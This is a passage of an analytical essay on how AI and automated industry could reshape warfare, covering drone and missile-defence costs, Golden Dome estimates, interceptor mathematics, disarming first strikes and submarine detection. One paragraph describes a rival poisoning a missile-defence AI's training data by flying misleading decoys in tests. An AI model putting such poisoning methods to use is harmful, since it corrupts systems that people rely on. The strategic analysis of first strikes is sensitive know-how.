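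Guns were by far the cheapest defence. Hvylya, citing a RUSI analysis, reports that coalition forces fired about 509,500 rounds in the first 16 days for roughly $25 million, the price of six Patriot interceptors, while spending at least $19 billion on missile interceptors. Each gun protects only a small area, though, so a country would need a great many to cover its cities and factories. Fighter jets can also shoot drones down fairly cheaply with guided rockets from about six miles away, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. The United States also copied the attacker's weapon, but its LUCAS drone, which CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* calls a clone of the Shahed, was still available only in limited numbers.

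Two months before the Iran war, the US Army's chief of staff warned that Patriot and THAAD stocks would stay critically low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Months of successful defence made the shortage worse and left the United States less ready for a war with China. In November, when President Trump was considering a return to war with Iran, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) still described a few stocks as critically short. An automated arms industry would be most valuable in this situation, since it could refill the depots between wars.

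### Quantity against quality with AI

In January 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied Lanchester's law to AI-controlled aircraft in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). The paper compares quantity with quality, hiding with finding, central with local command, and cyberattack with cyberdefence. In its main example, 950 cheap robotic aircraft fight 300 advanced ones that are each nine times as effective (described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*).

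The cheap force has a strength of 950², or 902,500, and the advanced force has 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap force wins, but it loses about 650 aircraft. The nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND researchers think this is about the largest advantage in quality a country could have over a capable enemy.

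A crewed Chinese J-20 would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 200 J-20s would cost about as much as 950 of the robotic fighters. A country might therefore buy a larger force for less money, whereas in earlier wars the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more.

The victory depends on all 950 aircraft reaching the same fight. A stealthy fighter can choose when to attack and leave before most of its enemies arrive, just as Green beat Red by splitting Red's tanks into two groups. Cheap aircraft may also lack the range to reach the battle. The calculation shows that numbers could beat a very large lead in quality, but not how often they would.

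AI could also make numbers count for less by helping forces hide. The RAND researchers imagine software that controls thousands of decoys, fakes radio traffic and moves real units when no satellite can see them. An enemy that can't tell tanks from decoys is firing blindly again, so its strength no longer grows with the square of its numbers. Better AI would help the enemy analyse its sensor data, but it couldn't analyse what the sensors had never collected. Automated factories could also mass-produce decoys, which are simpler to build than tanks.

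*Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, argues that large numbers of cheap drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. Such drones could help China even more, because it has the factories and magnets to make them.

### Weapons without crews

In 1944 Germany could build aircraft faster than it could train pilots to fly them. Autonomous aircraft would remove this limit, because an air force could copy its best piloting software to every aircraft. They also need no cockpit or ejection seat, and because they need no training flights, an air force could store them for years, as it does missiles, and test them occasionally. A sudden increase in factory output could then increase military strength within months, without waiting for crews to be trained.

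Weapons still depend heavily on people. Ukraine's $2,000 interceptor drones, for example, need trained pilots. Governments have strong reasons to reduce this dependence. Urbanski's commentary for RUSI reports that Russia has suffered about 1.4 million dead and wounded, that China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050, and that Germany is struggling to recruit the 260,000 soldiers it has promised NATO.

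Crewless forces would have weaknesses of their own. Thousands of machines that run the same software share the same flaws, so one successful cyberattack could disable them all. Horowitz also points out that drones in a swarm have to communicate, which gives the enemy a signal to jam or hack. He suggests that an army might prefer to have one person oversee 50 weapons that don't communicate with one another and that guide themselves over the last two kilometres.

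A government that loses only machines would find it easier to go to war. Some of the officials interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would make war less politically damaging and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. War would be riskless only against an enemy that couldn't strike back. Iran, for example, hit oil and gas facilities in the Gulf, and Russian drones regularly kill civilians in Ukrainian cities far from the front.

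Binder is more worried about how crewless forces would affect politics at home. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and fight, which has given citizens some power over them. In an automated state, machines could do the fighting and produce the wealth that the government taxes. Binder compares such a state to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore their people and often do.

Norway shows that this outcome can be avoided. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when the oil was found. Many democracies have also abolished conscription without giving up elections. But their governments still depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, which robots might never do. If private companies owned most of the machines, the government would still depend on taxes, but from a few owners instead of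 millions of workers. Binder thinks people can prevent the worst outcome, because the machines are no better suited to building weapons than houses.

### Factories as targets

Greater output is useful only while the factories survive. In early 1944 Allied bombers hit every aircraft plant they knew of in Germany, but the country still built more aircraft that year than ever before. Bombs destroyed buildings more easily than the heavy machine tools inside them, and the Germans moved production to many smaller sites.

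Attacks on fuel had a much greater effect. Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal, in a few large plants that it couldn't move. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, these plants made 175,000 tons of aviation fuel in April 1944 and only 5,000 in September. The survey also concluded that attacks on power stations would have seriously harmed war production, but the Allies never made the stations a main target.

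The war in Ukraine follows a similar pattern. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that Ukrainian strikes may have disrupted months of Russian drone and missile production, as well as damaging refineries. Yet the Russian drone complex at Alabuga added 340 hectares of buildings in a year, according to Harasym and colleagues. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power supply, but Ukraine expects to make more than twice as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, many of them in small workshops.

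An automated industrial base could repair itself, which should make it harder to cripple. In Binder's growth formula, bombing would have the same effect as faster depreciation. Industry that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69%, so an enemy would have to destroy almost 6% of it every month to stop its growth. A single attack that destroyed half of it would set it back by only a year.

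Automated industry would be much easier to cripple in its early years, while it was small and concentrated, than after it had spread across a country. If electricity output still took four years to double, an enemy could stop its growth by destroying about 1.4% of generating capacity each month. These figures also assume that the damage is spread evenly, whereas an enemy would aim for whatever was hardest to replace, which might be power stations, chip factories or the data centres that control the robots. German workers could clear rubble by hand after an air raid in 1944, but robots could do nothing without power or computing. A government could reduce this danger by spreading generators and computers among many sites, though this would cost money and slow growth.

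### Resolve between nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on the country that owns them. Ukraine has bombed refineries and arms plants deep inside Russia, and Russia hasn't answered with nuclear weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear powers can still pressure and even fight one another, but that there is a limit to what either can force the other to accept, because threatening the other's territory or the survival of its government risks nuclear war. They trace this idea to the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis.

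Beyond that limit, the "balance of nerves" matters more than the number of weapons. Conventional strength still helps with smaller demands, and a country with a huge robot army might advance in steps that each seemed too minor to justify a nuclear response. But its rival could threaten to escalate at any step, and neither side could be sure where the other would stop. Lower casualties might make the leading country bolder, but they could also make its commitment less convincing, because an attack on a garrison of robots would not create the same pressure to respond as an attack on soldiers. Schelling argued that the small American garrison in West Berlin deterred the Soviet Union because an attack would have killed Americans, which no president could have ignored.

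The United States has accepted this limit in its dealings with Russia, despite having a far larger economy and stronger conventional forces. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States has sent Ukraine weapons, money and intelligence but has not sent troops to fight, largely for fear of nuclear war.

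## Missile defence built in quantity

Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger country can demand of a weaker one that has them. A defence that stopped nearly every missile fired in retaliation would remove that limit. Engineers have hit long-range missiles in tests since the early 1960s, but no country has been able to afford enough interceptors to stop a large attack. Whether automated industry could change that depends on how many interceptors a defence needs and how far AI could cut their price.

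### Three phases of flight

In the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, the missile's engines burn so brightly that satellites can easily detect them. The missile hasn't yet released its warheads, so one hit can destroy them all. But the interceptor has to be close by, and since most launch sites are deep inside enemy territory, this usually means placing it in orbit.

In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. That gives ground-based interceptors time to travel far, so a few bases can protect a whole continent. But by then, one missile may have released ten or more warheads and many decoys. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so sensors have trouble telling them apart.

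In the terminal phase, air resistance slows the decoys and exposes the warheads. The defender then has less than 30 seconds to hit them. Each battery can protect only a small area, so a country would need batteries around every city it wanted to save.

### Why earlier defences failed

In the 1960s, the US Army designed Nike-X, a defence covering the last two phases. Long-range Spartan missiles would attack warheads in space, and Sprint missiles, which reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds, would intercept those that got through. Large cities might have needed several Sprint batteries each, and the Soviet Union was building hundreds of missiles. In 1967 the government reduced the plan to a thin defence of 480 Spartans and 192 Sprints, and later decided to protect only missile silos. The only completed site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in 1975, and Congress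 voted to stop funding it the same year.

President Reagan tried again in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Its researchers studied lasers and particle beams, but neither reached production. The most practical proposal was Brilliant Pebbles, a network of 10,000 small interceptors in orbit. Each would travel inside a "life jacket", a small satellite that would supply power, protection and information about its target. A later version had 4,600 interceptors, but the Clinton administration cancelled the programme in 1993.

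Brilliant Pebbles interceptors were expected to be cheap. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) converts a 1991 government estimate to about $1.3 million per interceptor in 2026 dollars, or $3.4 million with management and other fees. Nobody built enough of them to test that estimate. Clementine, a Moon probe that used much of the same technology, cost about $91 million in today's money, though single research spacecraft are generally expensive.

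Pimpale concludes that cost and production volume held back missile defence, while the physics was sound. This explains Nike-X well but SDI only partly, because many of SDI's weapons never worked and the Soviet Union collapsed before the programme ended.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Each costs about $70 million and has a 55% chance of destroying a warhead. Russia's missile defence system protects only Moscow, and China has no known nationwide system.

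### Golden Dome and its price

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is the nearest thing to a real test of what a national missile defence would cost. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be ready within three years. General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs it, has since raised the figure to $185 billion over ten years.

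The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) paper *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that could do what Trump ordered. Because the Pentagon hadn't published its design, CBO priced a hypothetical system with four layers of interceptors, one in orbit and three on the surface.

The layer in orbit accounts for about 60% of the total. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's assumptions about it:

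- It has 7,800 armed satellites at an average cost of $22 million each.
- They orbit 300 to 500 kilometres up, where thin air drags them down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes about 30,000 satellites.
- They can engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time, with two shots at each.
- The layer costs $723 billion to buy and $20 billion to operate over the 20 years.

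CBO warns that Russia or China could overwhelm this system with the missiles they already have.

Guetlein objects that outside groups misunderstand the design. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he told lawmakers these groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". This is a reasonable complaint about ground-based interceptors, which the United States has bought for decades, but it is less convincing for armed satellites, because there is no older system whose cost CBO could multiply. The Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

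The gap between the two estimates comes partly from their different time spans and probably also from a smaller ambition. In September 2026 Guetlein said that the first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing weapons to guard against a small attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons.

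The armed satellites may never go into production. Guetlein told Congress that the Pentagon wouldn't build boost-phase interceptors unless it could do so affordably. Without them, CBO's total falls to $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports. Twelve companies entered a $3.2 billion contest to develop prototypes. At the end of November, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped five of them from parts of the contest after weak results in the first round of tests. SpaceX lost its place in the software group but is still competing to build hardware (CNA, *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). The final test, an attempt to destroy a missile in flight, is due in 2029, and ExecutiveGov reports that the weapons can't be bought before 2030.

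Money may run out sooner. The White House budget office lists $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, but all except $398 million depends on a special bill that the Senate can pass without Democratic votes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that this money was unlikely to come. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have doubts about the cost and the need for armed satellites, according to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*.

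### Why ten missiles require 7,800 satellites

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far from a given launch site to reach a missile fired from it. In CBO's system, 7,800 satellites keep about 20 within reach of a launch, or about one in 390.

Stein and colleagues modelled how many satellites a defence would need against different missiles. If the size of the launch area is left out, their model comes to roughly this:

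N = M × 4R² sin(L) / [v(t_b − t_r)]²

*N* is the number of satellites needed to give the defender one shot at each of *M* missiles launched together. *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* is the highest latitude the satellites must cover, and *v* is the interceptor's speed. The missile's engines burn for *t_b* seconds. The defender needs *t_r* seconds, the release time, to detect the launch and fire. The expression in square brackets is the distance an interceptor can travel before the engines stop. If that distance halves, the defence needs four times as many satellites.

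China has 110 missile silos near the city of Hami. The table applies the formula to these silos, assuming interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second and a release time of 30 seconds.

| Missile's burn time | Interceptor's reach | Satellites for one shot at each missile |
|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 640 km | about 29,000 |
| 100 seconds | 280 km | about 154,000 |

The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile could burn out in 100 seconds if its designers accepted 5% more weight. This small change would force the defender to build five times as many satellites. China would have to replace its existing missiles to make the change, but governments eventually replace their missiles anyway.

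Supporters of Brilliant Pebbles underestimated this problem. In 1990 Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller assumed that the defence would have about 600 seconds to stop a Soviet SS-18 missile, including the time the missile took to release its warheads. Stein and colleagues calculate that its engines burned for only about 250 seconds. After that, each second of delay could let more warheads escape. If the defence took 30 seconds to release its interceptors, stopping the missile before burnout would require almost seven times as many satellites as the 600-second figure implies.

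AI could help by shortening the delay before release. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, cutting that delay from 45 seconds to 15 would more than halve the number of satellites needed. But 15 seconds leaves no time for a person to decide, and an automatic system might attack a peaceful space launch. Stein and colleagues also think CBO had already assumed a delay of about 15 seconds, so faster decisions wouldn't make CBO's system much cheaper.

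### The cost of stopping one more missile

CBO's system needs 780 satellites for each missile it can engage. At $22 million each, they cost about $17 billion. If the rival pays $100 million for a missile, a round figure chosen for illustration, the cost-exchange ratio is about 170 to one. The defender's costs would have to fall by that factor before it could counter each new missile for what the rival spends on it.

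| Assumed price of a missile | Cost cut needed for parity | Cost ratio after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 340-fold | 34 to 1 |
| $100 million | 170-fold | 17 to 1 |
| $200 million | 86-fold | 9 to 1 |

These ratios cover only the first set of satellites. Including replacements over 20 years, CBO's orbital layer costs $74 billion for each missile it can engage, while a missile in a silo can last for decades with maintenance.

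The calculation applies to missiles launched together from one area, so it underestimates the defence if the rival's launch sites are far apart. Different satellites would then be within reach of each site, and the same constellation could engage more missiles in total. The calculation also doesn't account for misses, so fewer missiles would be stopped than engaged. If armed satellites were as reliable as today's ground-based interceptors and took two shots at each of ten missiles, two missiles would get through on average.

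To make up for a ratio of 170 to one by size alone, the defender would need an economy 170 times as large as its rival's, or more than seven doublings. If the two economies started equal and each doubled every year once it had automated, the defender would need a head start of over seven years. A tenfold saving from AI would reduce this to about four years. Both are much longer than any lead the United States now has in AI.

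The United States has an economy 15 times as large as Russia's. With a tenfold saving on missile defence, it could counter each new $100 million Russian missile by spending only a slightly larger share of its output than Russia did. China does not share Russia's disadvantage in size. Russia could also restore the old cost ratio by buying missiles that burn out sooner.

### How many shots it takes to stop every warhead

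A defence in midcourse has to hit the warheads one by one. If each shot has a 55% chance of success and every shot is independent of the others, a warhead survives *n* shots with probability 0.45ⁿ. For an attack with 1,000 warheads, the expected number that get through is:

leaks = 1,000 × 0.45ⁿ

Firing eight interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads would let through 1.7 warheads on average, and firing nine would let through 0.76. To bring the average below one, a defender that fires every shot without waiting for results therefore needs 9,000 interceptors. Today's 44 would be enough for nine shots at only four warheads.

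Even with an average below one, nine shots at each warhead leave a 53% chance that at least one warhead gets through. To bring this below 1%, the defender would need 15 shots at each. It could reduce the average to fewer than two shots per warhead by firing one interceptor at a time and firing again only after a miss. But 20 minutes leaves time for only a few such rounds, and the defender would have to recognise a hit from thousands of kilometres away.

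The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. But interceptors of the same design share sensors and software, so a flaw that makes one miss could make them all miss. The last column below assumes a 1% chance that such a flaw defeats every shot.

| Shots at each warhead | Average leaks with independent shots | Average leaks with a 1% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 456 |
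| 4 | 41 | 51 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 11 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 10 |

Beyond nine shots, extra interceptors barely help. The average loss of ten targets comes from a defence that would work almost perfectly 99 times in 100 and lose all 1,000 targets the other time. A country could reduce this risk by building several different kinds of interceptor, but would give up some of the savings of mass production.

Decoys are an even cheaper way to overcome a large stock of interceptors. If nine convincing decoys accompany each of 1,000 warheads, the defender faces 10,000 objects and needs 90,000 interceptors instead of 9,000 for the same protection. With only 9,000, it can fire once at nine-tenths of the objects, and about half the warheads get through.

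Pimpale proposes testing each object with a laser. A short pulse would boil off a thin layer of the object's surface, and the vapour would push a light decoy slightly off course while barely moving a heavy warhead. Interceptors could then ignore the decoys. Lockheed Martin built a 300-kilowatt laser in 2023, and Pimpale thinks sorting objects would take less energy than destroying them. The idea has a good physical basis because a decoy heavy enough to pass as a warhead would take up weight that the missile could have used for another warhead. But it would require lasers in orbit, or on the ground in clear weather, that could hit thousands of small objects within minutes and measure tiny changes in their speed. SDI researchers had the same aim and never produced a working weapon.

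### Whether AI could cut the cost far enough

Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. His evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. In Pimpale's figures, their spending falls into three categories:

- Research and development takes 28% to 48%, mostly for engineers and analysis.
- Administration, sales and legal work take 21% to 22%.
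- Making and launching the rockets takes 31% to 51%. This covers technicians, materials and bought parts, as well as some office work.

The accounts support a large saving, but less than tenfold. If AI did all the work in the first two categories for nothing, the companies would still bear 31% to 51% of their present costs, a reduction by a factor of between two and just over three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting manufacturing costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some bought parts could become much cheaper, as Pimpale's star-tracker example suggests, but there is less to save on metal, propellant and assembly.

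The two companies are also a poor guide to mass production. They build few rockets and are still developing new ones, so research takes an unusually large share of their spending. A company that made 30,000 identical satellites would spread its design costs over all of them. In CBO's estimate, 30,000 satellites at $22 million each account for about $660 billion of the $723 billion total, so most of any saving would have to come from the price of each satellite. Robots that did the physical work, as in Binder's automated economy, would lower that price much more than AI engineers alone.

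In his longer analysis, Pimpale goes well beyond a tenfold saving and proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. Half of this would pay for launches, assuming that each interceptor weighs a tonne and that reusable rockets cut the price of reaching orbit from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. The other half would pay for the interceptors, at $100,000 each. He starts from an old official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, about $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money, and guesses that AI and mass production would cut the cost to between $50,000 and $200,000.

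His starting price, based on a figure of $1.6 billion for several thousand interceptors, is probably too low. The 1991 breakdown that Stein and colleagues use also lists $1.6 billion for the interceptors, but adds $0.9 billion for the life jackets and $3.9 billion for other fees. More recent designs cost more too. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton's 2025 proposal for 2,000 armed satellites works out at nearly $12 million per satellite, including development but not launch.

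Pimpale's interceptors cost $200,000 each including launch, 1/110 of CBO's price. At a tenth of CBO's price, each would cost $2.2 million, and 100,000 satellites would cost $220 billion. Replacing a fifth of them every year would cost $44 billion a year. The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could afford this if it wanted to. But winning a race against a rival that keeps adding missiles would be harder than paying for the defence once.

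Even at Pimpale's price of $200,000 per satellite, the defence would cost more than the missiles it stops. He supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 satellites, so 100,000 could stop ten fired from the same place. At that ratio, the satellites would cost $2 billion for each missile, or 20 times the missile's assumed price of $100 million. With CBO's more favourable figure of 780 satellites for each missile, the cost falls to $156 million, which is close to the price of the missile. Armed satellites would therefore have to become more than 100 times cheaper than CBO expects to come close to matching a rival's missiles dollar for dollar.

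Ground-based interceptors are a better prospect. Pimpale expects their price to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, partly because of AI and partly because a company like SpaceX could already build them for a quarter of the price. He also wants each one to carry dozens of small kill vehicles, which steer themselves into the warheads. He thinks such a force could very likely stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

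At 55% success per shot, nine shots at each of those 320 warheads would take 2,880 kill vehicles. If each interceptor carried ten, the defender would need 288 interceptors, which would cost about $0.9 billion at Pimpale's price of $3 million each. The cost would be higher in practice, because that price is for an interceptor that meets today's requirements. A silo for each interceptor, at the present $21 million, would add $6 billion, though several interceptors could share one. The rival's 20 missiles would cost $2 billion at the assumed price, so a saving of the size Pimpale predicts could make defence cheaper than attack in this case. Nine good decoys for each warhead would multiply the defender's costs by ten and make attack cheaper.

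### Defence against a weakened second strike

Pimpale doesn't expect missile defence to stop Russia's or China's whole arsenal, even with AI. He imagines a country that destroys most of its rival's missiles before launch and then has to stop the few dozen that survive. That is a much easier task, which weakens several objections.

One objection is that a rival could shoot down the armed satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, found that small ground-launched missiles could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at a fortieth of their cost. Russia and China have tested such missiles, though theirs are probably much more expensive than those in the study. Pimpale answers that after a surprise attack, the rival's surviving forces would be scattered and have few anti-satellite weapons. But a rival would avoid this problem if it attacked the satellites during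 a crisis, before any nuclear strike.

The missiles most likely to survive a first strike are those on a submarine the attacker failed to find. Pimpale worries that a submarine could exhaust the nearby interceptors by firing ten or more missiles in a row, but he also estimates that it fires only about one a minute. Satellites in low orbit travel a distance equal to an interceptor's range in two or three minutes, so more interceptors would come within range while the submarine was still firing. One submarine would therefore be easier for an orbital defence to defend against than a field of silos that launched all its missiles at once.

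Even so, the attacker could not be sure of escaping harm. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and that before attacking, a state would need to be very confident that it could remove all of its rival's weapons. If 200 warheads reached space and the attacker's defences fired nine independent shots at each, the chance of at least one getting through would be about one in seven. A democracy at peace would almost certainly not accept the loss of a city or two, though Pimpale notes that a government already at war, or one that cared less about its people, might.

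Leaders would find it hard to gain confidence in a missile defence before an attack, because no country can rehearse against hundreds of real enemy warheads. They would have to rely on simulations and small tests. Lalwani asked whether a president would fully trust an AI system that reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president would have similar doubts about software that had never sorted real Chinese warheads from decoys.

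The rival could make those doubts worse by spoiling the data. Pimpale lists data poisoning, planting false examples in an AI system's training data, among the options of a country that has fallen behind. For missile defence, the rival might be able to do this without breaking into a computer, because much of what a defender knows about enemy decoys comes from watching the enemy's test flights. The rival could fly one kind of decoy in tests and keep a better kind for war. Lasers that measured an object's response to a push would be harder to fool, because they would depend less on what earlier decoys looked like.

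Pimpale estimates that building the defence would also take three to five years, and accepts that nobody could disguise the work. During that time the rival could build more missiles or fit its existing ones with better decoys. If satellites last five years, maintaining a fleet of 100,000 means launching 20,000 new ones every year, about twice the number in the whole Starlink internet network. If each weighed a tonne, this would take more than three flights a day by Falcon 9, SpaceX's most-used rocket.

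Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect this sort of contest, with each side responding to the other's moves. Pimpale agrees but thinks the country with better AI would find new responses faster. That is likely for software, which engineers can update on satellites already in orbit, but less likely for hardware. If a rival introduced missiles that burned out in half the time, the country with better AI would still have to launch several times as many satellites, even if its AI quickly calculated how many it needed.

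### Weapons that avoid missile defences

A rival could deliver nuclear weapons with cruise missiles, which fly close to the ground like small aircraft instead of passing through space. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* describes defences against ballistic missiles as poorly suited to stopping cruise missiles. Defending against them would require separate radars and interceptors all over the country.

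Pimpale replies that most cruise missiles have a short range, so a ship, submarine or aircraft must carry them near their targets, and few of these would survive a first strike. Slower cruise missiles are also vulnerable to ordinary air defences. Arms Control Association's *CBO Projects Skyrocketing Missile Defense Costs* reports that CBO also doubted that an enemy would choose them for a large attack on the United States. These arguments are weaker against Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia is developing. In theory it has unlimited range, so Russia could launch it from deep inside its own territory. A country that had lost confidence in its ballistic missiles would also have a new reason to choose cruise missiles.

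Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on ordinary ballistic missiles, then glide through the upper atmosphere and change course on the way. This defeats interceptors that rely on a predictable path through space. Armed satellites could still hit the gliders in the boost phase, before they separate from the missile. Gliders are also heavy, which limits how many a missile can carry. Russia's Sarmat can carry 16 ordinary warheads but only three Avangard gliders, so a rival that switched to gliders could send far fewer weapons.

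Russia has also built Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo about 80 feet long that would explode off an enemy's coast. Missile defences can't stop it. Pimpale considers it the least credible of these threats, since it can attack only coastal targets and outsiders have not confirmed Russia's claims about it. He suggests detecting it with sonar near the main coastal cities and stopping it with ordinary torpedoes. That would be difficult if Poseidon really can travel at 100 knots, faster than most torpedoes, because the defender would have to meet it head-on. A weapon limited to the coast could also still do enormous damage, since coastal cities include New York, Los Angeles and Shanghai.

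A state could avoid every sensor that watches the sky by smuggling a bomb into its rival's country before a war and hiding it in a shipping container or a building. But it would have to keep control of the weapon from abroad, possibly for years, and the rival might treat its discovery as an act of war. A secret bomb also deters nobody, and announcing it would start a search. Smuggling is therefore a poor substitute for hundreds of missiles. It could still discourage an attack if the stronger country's leader couldn't rule out that a few bombs were already in place, since the leader might be unwilling to risk losing even one city.

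## Finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces

An attacker that wanted its missile defence to face only a few missiles would have to hit its rival's silos, submarines and mobile launchers at almost the same time, because the rival could fire any weapons left for later. Suppose the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying all the silos, a 95% chance of destroying all the submarines and a 95% chance of destroying all the launchers. If these chances were independent, it would have only about an 86% chance of destroying all three groups.

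### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together:

1. Prevent the victim from launching on warning.
2. Track the victim's submarines in real time and destroy them within minutes.
3. Find the mobile launchers, which are easy to destroy once the attacker knows where they are.
4. Hit every silo almost directly.
5. Intercept the missiles that survive.
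6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the deep reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons.

He argues that these have been out of reach because they are too expensive, not because they are physically impossible. This is plausible for satellites and interceptors but doesn't apply to the taboo, which doesn't depend on cost.

In his longer analysis, Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could, within two to five years, gain the ability to disarm a rival. Building the network to find submarines would take two to four years. He places this scenario in the mid-2030s and thinks only the United States and China could attempt it. Most of the plan relies on much larger numbers of known technologies: radar and optical satellites, undersea drones and accurate missiles.

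### Silos and accurate missiles

Silos don't move, so the attacker's problem is accuracy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press used maps and unclassified models to study how well modern weapons could destroy a nuclear arsenal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (Belfer Center, 2017) summarises their results. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. They estimate that this had risen to about 90% by 2017 because missile guidance and submarine navigation had improved.

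The table shows how many of 200 silos would survive on average if each warhead's success were independent of the others.

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Survivors at 9% | Survivors at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 20 |
| 2 | 166 | 2 |
| 3 | 151 | 0.2 |

Mass production could make up for poor accuracy, but very inefficiently. With the missiles of 1985, an attacker would need 49 warheads per silo, or 9,800 in all, to do what 400 modern warheads could do. Even three modern warheads per silo would leave an 18% chance that at least one silo survived. Extra warheads would not help against silos that had already fired their missiles.

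More accurate warheads can also be less powerful. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the power. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-powered weapons could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, a toll that governments have accepted in other wars. But that estimate holds only if the strike works and the victim doesn't retaliate. Leaders may also object to using nuclear weapons at all, even if they expect few deaths.

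### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

In the past, experts were too confident that nuclear forces could stay hidden. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses declassified records and earlier histories to show how much American intelligence had found. In the 1950s, most strategists at RAND assumed that the United States couldn't locate even Soviet air bases, but American officials had debriefed over 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and beginning in 1960, satellites photographed the whole country.

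Submarines seemed a much harder target, but early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy listened for them with hydrophones, or underwater microphones, on the seabed. Sound can travel hundreds of miles with little loss near the depth where it moves most slowly, because it bends back towards that depth.

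At their best, the hydrophones placed a submarine within a radius of about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European military organisation. Aircraft and quiet attack submarines then searched that area, which is about the size of Belgium. An attack submarine could sometimes follow its target for an entire patrol. American submarines collided with the ones they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

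Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. A successful strike would have required more than finding the Soviet submarines, and by the late 1960s the Soviet Union could launch its land-based missiles within minutes in a crisis.

The Soviet Union eventually adapted. Longer-range missiles let its submarines stay in protected waters near home, known as bastions, and its newer submarines were quieter. The American advantage lasted perhaps two decades. In 2018, a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States couldn't be sure of finding China's missile submarines when a crisis began.

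### What sensors can detect

Pimpale's analysis covers several ways to detect a submarine, each with a physical limit.

| Sensor | What it detects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Noise from machinery and propellers | The ocean's own noise drowns out quiet submarines |
| Active sonar | The echo of a sound pulse | Range of roughly 50 to 100 km, and the pulse gives away the searcher |
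| Radar satellite | A wake on the sea surface | Deep, slow submarines leave little trace |
| Lidar satellite | Laser light reflected from the hull | Reaches about 200 metres down, and clouds block it |
| Magnetic sensor | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | The signal falls with the cube of distance |

Neither kind of satellite works through sea ice. Pimpale accepts that none of these sensors would be enough alone, and expects AI to combine their data.

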